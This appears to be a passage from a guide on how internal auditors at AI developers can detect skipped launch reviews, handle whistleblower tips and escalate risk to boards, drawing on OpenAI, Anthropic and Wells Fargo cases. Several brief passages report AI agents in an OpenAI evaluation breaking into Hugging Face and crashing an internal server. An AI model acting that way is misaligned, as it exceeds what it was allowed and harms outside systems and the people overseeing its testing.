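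Employees will also report more false alarms about launches than about theft. An accountant who sees a payment to a fake supplier knows it is wrong, but a tester who asked for two more weeks and then saw the model released on schedule may not know that the chief executive had properly overruled the request in a memo.

Anonymity is also weaker, because perhaps only six people saw a particular test result, while thousands may know about a fraud in a sales department. As with fraud, though, staff often know of a problem before any auditor does, and many of them expect to suffer for reporting it.

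### Where staff can report a bypass

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to provide an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and the company's response with its officers and directors, except any accused in that report. It may not retaliate against these employees for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and it may not use contracts to prevent such reports.

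The protection covers reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. The protection probably covers a safety tester but not a release engineer, who may be the only person to see access open without a safety report.

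California's general whistleblower statute might still protect that engineer, since it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a public agency or a supervisor. Skipping a step may violate SB 53 if the step is in the published framework, but may not if it exists only in unpublished rules.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but that protection may not help her much if an American employer dismisses her.

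OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a suspected violation under the company's policy on raising concerns, and commits OpenAI to investigating. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised a way to report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Any reporting channel needs a second route like this, because a report may be about the person who normally receives them.

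With the audit committee's agreement, an auditor can test a hotline by submitting a trial report that accuses a fictitious senior manager. The auditor then checks who opened the report, how long it took to reach a director, and whether the promised reply arrived.

Many reports never enter the formal channel. ACFE found that whistleblowers who told a person instead of using a hotline most often told their direct supervisor (32% of cases). A developer should therefore require supervisors to pass on, within a day, any claim that a review step was skipped, even a casual one.

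### Why people stay silent

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 has since closed part of this gap for some employees in that state.

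Sayidali and colleagues also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and coworkers considering making a report may not know either.

A larger dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared some of the information with an outside group that evaluates AI models, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).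 OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Speaking to Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), it also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang says she heard that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's e-mail. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three write that the company had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message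 by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking information about the Astra model to the press.

These accounts are partly compatible. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the METR investigation, so someone could have broken a rule in good faith. All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in September, but Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked those remarks to the dismissals. Their letter does not allege that OpenAI released a model without a required review, so the dismissals are not evidence that it bypassed one.

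They may still make it harder to find one. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and this could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three decisions. Employees who do not know which conversation a colleague lost his job over will tend to avoid all similar conversations, including useful ones with an auditor. The letter's request that OpenAI set out how staff may work with outside safety groups seems a reasonable remedy whoever is right. SB 53 would not obviously have helped, since it protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, not to outside evaluators.

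Internal audit can make retaliation harder by reviewing the file before the company dismisses anyone who has reported a safety concern in the past year. The auditor checks whether the disciplinary investigation began before or after the report, and how the company treated others who broke the same rule but had not reported a concern. If those people got only a warning, the directors should hear about the difference before the dismissal takes effect.

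### David Robinson's resignation

Some employees criticise a company only once they have left it. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He published his reasons in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026 and told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

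Few people could know more about how OpenAI documented its launches, so his exact allegations matter. The table draws on the passages of his essay in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

| Robinson's criticism | Subject | Records an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes | Workload | Time between the last test result and the finished report, for each of the 12 launches |
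| OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures | Release strategy | Serious incidents after launches that had passed every step |
| He never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or reactors run without melting down | Staffing | Hiring records |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Control of testing | Logs from the test environment |

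None of these is a claim that OpenAI launched a model without a required test or approval. A company can rush its review and still complete every step, and Robinson argues that the problem goes beyond specific rules. His resignation is not proof of a bypass, though he might not have mentioned one if it had happened, because he was writing about the industry's culture and may also have had duties of confidentiality.

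OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, five days before the essay appeared, supports this. The complaint about workload could still be valid, because a company can stop one launch and still rush the others.

An auditor at OpenAI would have wanted to go through the 12 launches with Robinson one at a time. Robinson could probably have said whether the tests for each launch were complete when he wrote the report, and whether anyone had asked him to soften it.

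Several departures at once can also point to a problem. Suppose a testing team of 12 normally loses 15% of its members a year, or about 3.75% a quarter. If people left independently, the chance of losing four or more in one quarter would be about 0.08%. But colleagues often leave together, for example when a rival hires half a team, so the true chance is much higher. Such a cluster is a reason to interview everyone who left and look closely at the team's recent launches, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

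### Exit interviews about named launches

Ordinary exit interviews tend to produce remarks about pay and managers. To learn about bypasses, someone from internal audit should hold a separate interview, without the employee's manager or the personnel department. The auditor brings a list of the launches that the person worked on, taken from the access logs, and asks about each by name:

1. Which parts of the review were unfinished when people outside the team first got access?
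2. Did anyone ask you to change a result, a rating or a date, or to leave something out?
3. Did the person who approved the launch receive your full advice?
4. Did the launch use an exception, and did you see it before the launch?
5. Which message, ticket or log would confirm what you have told me?
6. Who else was there?

The auditor ends by asking whether any launch is missing from the list. This may be the most valuable question, because an auditor working from the company's records cannot examine a launch they omit.

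The auditor should interview departing employees before they sign any departure agreement. The company should confirm in writing that no confidentiality or non-disparagement term applies to what they tell internal audit or a public authority. Some people will speak more freely once they have a new job, so the auditor can offer a second conversation three months later.

Everyone who worked on launches should get the same interview, including people who leave on good terms. If the auditor interviewed only unhappy employees, being interviewed would mark someone as a likely source. Talking to contented leavers also lets the auditor compare accounts. If four people describe a launch as orderly and one describes chaos, the auditor knows to ask what the fifth saw that the others did not.

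### Turning a tip into a test of records

An auditor should use a tip mainly to decide which records to examine, and should not report a bypass to the board on one person's word. Before opening any file, the auditor restates the tip as a claim that a record could confirm or refute, and writes down what each result would look like. This makes it harder to read an ambiguous file as confirmation. The auditor then copies the relevant logs before talking to the people involved.

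Here is how this might work for four tips at the invented developer.

| Tip | Claim to test | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They cut our testing short in March" | Testers had fewer than 10 working days | Testers' access log and deadline | True: they had 5, and the approval came two days after the release |
| "The chief executive ignored the safety team in June" | No valid overrule exists | Advisory group's report and the chief executive's memo | False: the memo dates from before the launch and answers the advice |
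| "I asked for the approval, and my manager said it would follow" | A manager knew that the approval was missing | Engineer's messages and approval system | True: the message exists, and the approval never came |
| "Nobody here takes safety seriously" | None yet | None yet | The auditor asks for a launch or a date |

The comparison of dates had already flagged the first launch and the third, which is one of the two without any approval. From the dates alone, the missing approval could have been an oversight, but the message in the third tip shows that a manager knew about it and let the launch go ahead.

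An auditor can expose a source without naming them. If the auditor asks for the logs of one launch the day after a tester complained about it, the manager can guess who talked. The auditor should instead request the same records for every launch that quarter. Regularly picking some launches at random for closer examination also protects sources, because a request then does not imply that anyone complained. The auditor should write the claim in the case file in their own words, since the original wording can identify the source, and keep the source's name in a separate file that only one or two people can open.

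The auditor should not promise a source complete secrecy. A court may order the company to hand over its files, and if only two people attended a meeting, asking about it exposes the source. The auditor should explain this before the source gives details, and ask whether a document could support the same finding without relying on the source.

### False, vague and self-interested tips

Most tips about launches may be wrong and still be worth checking. Three of the invented developer's 60 launches were unrecorded bypasses. Suppose that each bypass has a 40% chance of producing a tip, and that each of the other 57 launches has a 4% chance of producing a mistaken one. The auditor can expect

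3 × 0.40 = 1.2 correct tips and 57 × 0.04 ≈ 2.3 mistaken ones.

About a third of the tips would then be correct. That is far too few to accuse anyone based on a tip alone, but a launch named in a tip is about seven times as likely to be a bypass as one picked at random, and checking the dates may take only an hour.

Vague tips are harder to use because they give the auditor nothing to look up. A web form that lets an anonymous person answer questions is therefore much better than a voicemail box. In the ACFE survey, 46% of the people who used a formal channel chose a web form, and 23% telephoned. The auditor should ask for one fact, such as a month or a product, rather than the whole story, which might identify the source. If no answer comes, the auditor keeps the tip on file in case a second one clarifies it, though even two similar tips may have a single origin.

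People also report for selfish reasons. An engineer may want a rival's promotion, a dismissed employee may want a better settlement, and someone leaving for another developer may want to embarrass the old one. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Motives like these are a reason to give less weight to a person's opinions and unsupported recollections, but they don't affect whether an approval is dated 12 March. An auditor who dismissed every resentful source would lose many of the best-informed ones, because someone who objected to a bypass and was overruled is likely to be resentful.

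The company should not punish anyone for a mistaken tip, and the tester who misread the June overrule deserves as much explanation of the records as the auditor can share. Discipline is appropriate only if the person knew the report was false, and someone outside the accused manager's team should decide whether they did. If the records clear the manager, the auditor should tell them so, provided they already knew of the accusation. Otherwise the message would reveal it.

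## Escalating when management accepts too much risk

An auditor who checks a tip against the records may find a complete file showing that the chief executive legitimately overruled the reviewers. The chief executive had the authority to decide, read the reviewers' advice and wrote down the reasons in time. The chief auditor may still believe that the launch is too dangerous and that the company is taking a bigger risk than its board allows.

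In the invented developer's June launch, the chief executive overruled the advisory group on Thursday 18 June, and the directors received the memo that afternoon. Suppose the chief auditor also read the memo and was not persuaded. The directors would have the case for the launch but not the auditor's objection, and only one working day would be left before the release on Monday 22 June.

### Standard 11.5, step by step

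The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets professional rules for internal auditors worldwide. Standard 11.5 of its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since 2025, applies when the chief auditor concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's "risk appetite or risk tolerance" allows. Roughly, risk appetite is how much risk the board will take overall, and risk tolerance is how much leeway it gives on a particular risk.

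The IIA recommends, but does not require, that the chief auditor first talk to the manager responsible for the risk, hear the manager's view and try to agree on a plan. This should settle many disagreements, because the manager may know of a safeguard that the auditor missed, or may agree to another test. Staff objections can also succeed without an auditor's help, as OpenAI researchers' objections did with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to NPR.

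If they cannot agree, the chief auditor must discuss the matter with senior management. If that does not resolve it, the chief auditor must take it to the board, which decides what to do.

At an AI developer, the first two steps are often combined because the chief executive, the most senior manager, makes the release decision. In that case, the auditor should go to the board after one conversation with the chief executive, as WorldCom's head of internal audit did when the chief financial officer asked her to wait.

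The IIA advises auditors to record the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the name of the person who accepted it, and the date of the discussion. Managers can accept a risk without saying so. If a product team promised in June to finish a test by August and has not started it by October, its manager has in practice accepted the risk of going without it. The IIA also treats slow progress on an agreed plan as possible evidence of acceptance.

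### Why the auditor does not resolve the risk

Under Standard 11.5, the chief auditor is not responsible for resolving the risk. An auditor who chose the safeguards for a launch would later have to judge whether they were good enough, and the executive could blame internal audit if they failed. The auditor also hasn't been given the job of weighing the model's dangers against its benefits.

Auditors can use this division of work as an excuse to forward a document and forget about it. The auditor should therefore make sure that the directors understood the objection and answered it. If the minutes record only that the board "noted" the concern, the board has not made a decision.

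### When the board has set no limit

If the board has set a precise limit on risk, the chief executive has no authority to approve a launch that exceeds it, and such a launch is a bypass. The hard cases are those where the limit is vague, as with OpenAI's promise to keep residual risk acceptable, or where the board has set no limit.

The previous rule was easier to apply in such cases. The IIA's *Standard 2600* required the chief auditor to raise any risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization". Under the current wording, the auditor must conclude that the risk exceeds the organisation's appetite or tolerance, which is hard if nobody has said what those are. The IIA allows professional judgement, though, and expects chief auditors to learn what the organisation will accept by talking to directors and senior managers.

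The company's published safety framework and the board's past decisions are the best written evidence of how much risk the board will accept. If the directors once delayed a model because its hacking tests were unfinished, another model with the same gap probably exceeds their limit. Once a year, the auditor can also describe ten hypothetical launches to the directors and record which ones they would allow. If the directors split evenly on one, the auditor knows to bring them any real launch that resembles it.

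If it is still unclear whether management has accepted too much risk, the auditor should report the risk anyway and tell the board that it has not set a risk limit for this kind of launch. An unnecessary report takes perhaps an hour of the directors' time.

### A launch days away

The IIA sets no deadlines, but suggests that the chief auditor and the board agree on how quickly to report. For a launch, they can set the deadline by working backwards from the release. Suppose the June model is due out at 10:00 on Monday. The board's committee needs 24 hours to assemble and 2 hours to decide, and the engineers need 2 hours to stop the release. The notice must arrive at least 28 hours before the launch, by 06:00 on Sunday. Because directors can be hard to reach on weekends, the auditor should aim to send it on Friday.

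| Deadline | Person to call | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, within two hours of reading the memo | The chief executive | Hear the reasons and propose a change, such as fewer customers in the first week |
| Thursday evening | The head of safety and the general counsel | Check the facts and any legal duties, without asking for permission |
| Friday, 10:00 | The chair of the board committee that oversees safety | Send the one-page notice and explain it by telephone |
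| Friday, 17:00 | The whole committee | Get a decision to proceed, add conditions or delay |

If the launch is only hours away, or has already happened, the auditor should call the chief executive and the committee chair within the hour. The chair needs a named deputy to take the call if the chair can't be reached.

Notices written this fast will sometimes contain mistakes. Under Standard 11.4, a chief auditor who finds a significant error in a final audit report must promptly send the correction to everyone who received the report. The same practice makes sense for an urgent notice, especially if the directors delayed a launch because of it.

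### A one-page notice

The notice below concerns the fictional developer's March launch, one of its three unrecorded bypasses. Internal audit had asked for the missing half of the tests, and the vice-president responsible for the product refused. The refusal made the earlier bypass a risk that management had accepted, as well as an unrecorded one.

| Heading | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Date and recipients | 2 December 2026, 11:00. To the chairs of the audit and safety committees; copy to the chief executive |
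| Decision needed | By 17:00 on Friday 4 December: may customers keep using this model while testers finish the review? |
| What happened | The company released the model on 10 March. Testers had had 5 of the required 10 working days. An executive approved the release on 12 March, two days late. The exception register has no entry. |
| Evidence | Testers' access log and deadline, request log, and the approval system's time stamp. Internal audit holds copies. |
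| Risk | Nobody has run the remaining tests. Customers have had access for 267 days. |
| Management's position | On 1 December the vice-president for products declined to finish the tests, because no customer has reported an incident. |
| Internal audit's view | A lack of reports does not replace the tests. Someone may have misused the model without the company noticing. |
| Options | Suspend access until the tests are complete; keep access open and finish the tests by 11 December; or accept the risk and record the reasons. |
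| What we do not know | Whether the missing tests would find anything, and who decided to shorten them. |

A real notice would also name the vice-president. The example opens with the decision because a director may read it on a phone between meetings. It leaves out how anyone might misuse the model because people forward emails. The line about what internal audit does not know may weaken the argument, but the directors would trust the next notice less if they discovered the gap themselves.

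For the June launch, the auditor would cite the limit that the risk seems to exceed instead of the broken rule, and explain where that limit comes from. The auditor should also attach the chief executive's full memo so that the directors can compare the two arguments.

### Whether internal audit should be able to halt a launch

A power to halt launches would be most useful when there is no time to escalate. A bad launch may also do far more harm than a short delay. Chief auditors have no sales targets and have made no promises to customers. If internal audit stopped 3 of 60 launches in a year for two days each, the delays would add up to six days.

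However, an auditor who can stop any launch shares responsibility for every launch that goes ahead. After a bad release, the executive could point out that internal audit had allowed it, and the auditor would be reviewing a decision they had helped make. The reviewers might object less firmly if they expected the auditor to catch whatever they missed or let pass. Executives would have a new reason to hide launches from internal audit, or to appoint a chief auditor who would never use the power.

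These objections seem decisive when the dispute is about how dangerous a model is. They are weaker when a required document is missing, but in that case the release system can block the launch automatically, and the auditor only has to check that the block works.

For disputes about danger, it would be better to let the chief auditor call an urgent meeting of a board committee that can halt a launch. The committee's chair could delay the release for up to 48 hours while its members assemble. A director would then be responsible for the delay, and the auditor could still audit the decision afterwards. The delay should end automatically so that a committee that never meets can't block a model indefinitely.

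### The case against David Julian

A chief auditor at an American bank who stays silent to avoid these arguments can face a personal penalty. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against David Julian, Wells Fargo's former chief auditor. Thousands of the bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC alleged that Julian had failed to identify the problem and report it to those above him, and sought a penalty of $2 million. Its lawyers raised this to $7 million in 2021. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative law judge recommended the higher sum, and the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) imposed it on 14 January 2025.

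The OCC found that Julian had known of the risk since October 2013, when the Los Angeles Times wrote about the bank's sales practices. In April 2014 he still gave the directors a report that rated the retail bank's risk management as satisfactory. In May 2015 he told the board's risk committee that his staff had audited sales practices and found nothing systemic, although they had done no audits designed to detect the misconduct. That October his department concluded that the management of sales risks needed improvement, but it never shared this opinion outside the department. He first reported a weak rating to the board in May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales targets.

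Julian argued that he had reported what he knew and had no duty to repeat what the directors already knew or were hearing from others. He said constant repetition would bury the reports that mattered, and he had a point, because directors who receive alarms every week stop reading them. The OCC answered that the misconduct had gone on for nearly four years, so the board evidently needed to hear more. It added that nobody could enforce a duty to report if an auditor could escape it by naming someone else who knew. The OCC's answer is more convincing, especially because Julian's own reports had been reassuring.

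Julian appealed to a federal court but soon settled, so no federal court ruled on whether he had done his job. On 25 April 2025, the OCC (2025) announced a settlement of $100,000, or 1.4% of the original penalty, and a personal cease-and-desist order. According to Texas Ally's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*, he did not admit wrongdoing, and the agency had come under new leadership that February.

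In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian called the extra $5 million retaliation for his refusal to settle. He also pointed to a May 2015 e-mail in which an OCC examiner wrote that the agency was giving management a "free ride" by blaming internal audit. The OCC maintained that its action was "warranted and fully supported", and cited a September 2016 e-mail in which Julian acknowledged that he did not think his department had tested for certain sales activity. The OCC had its own reasons to blame others, because it had admitted in 2017 that it acted too slowly on the bank's sales practices.

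Penalties in the related cases fell too. The penalty for Julian's deputy, Paul McLinko, went from $1.5 million to $50,000. The one for Claudia Russ Anderson, a risk executive, went from $10 million to nothing, as American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports.

So an auditor can be punished for silence, though less severely than the $7 million suggests. The OCC also faulted Julian for misleading the board and planning audits poorly, so the case does not show that he would have been penalized for silence alone. Even so, he fought the case for more than five years, and he could afford to only because Wells Fargo's insurance paid his lawyers.

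An auditor at an AI developer faces less personal risk, because the penalties under California's SB 53 fall on the company. The case still shows the danger of general reassurance. A chief auditor who tells the board that release controls are "generally effective" should also say which launches nobody has examined.

### Who would receive the notice at OpenAI

A nonprofit controls the company that runs OpenAI's business, and each has its own board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), made when OpenAI adopted this structure, describes two committees that could receive an auditor's notice. The usual recipient would be the company's Audit and Risk Committee, made up of independent directors. But the explicit power to halt a release belongs to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can use it even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.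 In these decisions its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. An auditor should therefore send the notice to both committees at once.

The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its questions had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging. But the group also notes that the committee's members are part-time directors, and it found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Three days before a launch, such a committee would depend heavily on the executives to explain the test results, and the auditor's page might be the only independent account it received.

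The events before the Hugging Face break-in show why lower-level decisions also need a route to the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the break-in followed. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The ten days after someone accepted a risk on 27 June were long enough to complete every step in Standard 11.5.

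Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He would probably listen to an auditor with a serious objection. But other directors may disagree with him about how much risk is acceptable, so the auditor still needs a limit that the whole board has agreed to.

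### Who would receive it at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the auditor should send the notice to a director who is not an executive, normally the head of the audit committee. Writing to the chair of the board would not be enough, because the chair is also a member of management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as both president and chair, so an auditor who objected to a decision by the chief executive would be writing to another executive.

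The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a sensible second recipient. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. However, the Trust's main power is to change the board, which takes longer than a weekend. It has a direct say in a risk assessment only when Anthropic relies largely on the marginal-risk argument.

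Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the Trust could help an auditor when the company is divided, but not when founders and staff agree on a launch.

Directors can find it hard to use even undisputed legal power. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A delay to one model is much easier for staff and investors to accept than the loss of a chief executive, and Kolter testified that his committee's requests had met no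 pushback. An auditor should therefore ask the board for the smallest decision that would deal with the risk.

### When the board sides with the executive

Once the directors have heard the objection and backed the executive, the chief auditor has done what Standard 11.5 requires. The auditor should record who decided, when and why, and ask what would make the directors reconsider. For the June launch, they might agree to meet again if, within the first month, users found that the model's hacking abilities exceeded its rating, a condition that would not hurt the executive if the memo was right.

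A regulator can help if the launch broke the law, because a board's decision to accept a risk does not excuse the company from SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. If a required report is missing, the auditor can go to the California Attorney General or the EU's AI Office, after checking which whistleblower protections apply. If the company followed every rule but the auditor thinks the model is too dangerous, the regulator may have nothing to enforce. OpenAI's senior managers have agreed to be available to the Attorney General's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Those meetings are better suited to discussing a series of overruled objections than to stopping one launch.

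The chief auditor can also resign. Resigning just before a launch may make the directors reconsider, but it works like a veto that the auditor can use only once. It also removes the person best placed to check whether the company keeps its promises about the model, and the successor may be more compliant. An auditor who loses an honest argument about one launch will usually do more good by staying. Resignation makes more sense if the directors tell the auditor to leave the objection out of a report, because staying would then mean signing one the auditor knows is misleading.

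An auditor who leaves is still not free to publish everything. Maintaining confidentiality is one of the IIA's 15 principles, and employment contracts usually require it too. The auditor also has good reason to keep some test results private, since they could help an attacker. The auditor can give a regulator the dates, the decision and the titles of the relevant documents, and the regulator can then demand the technical files from the company. Before taking the job, a chief auditor should ask for a contract that allows them to tell the whole board, the outside auditor and any regulator why they left.
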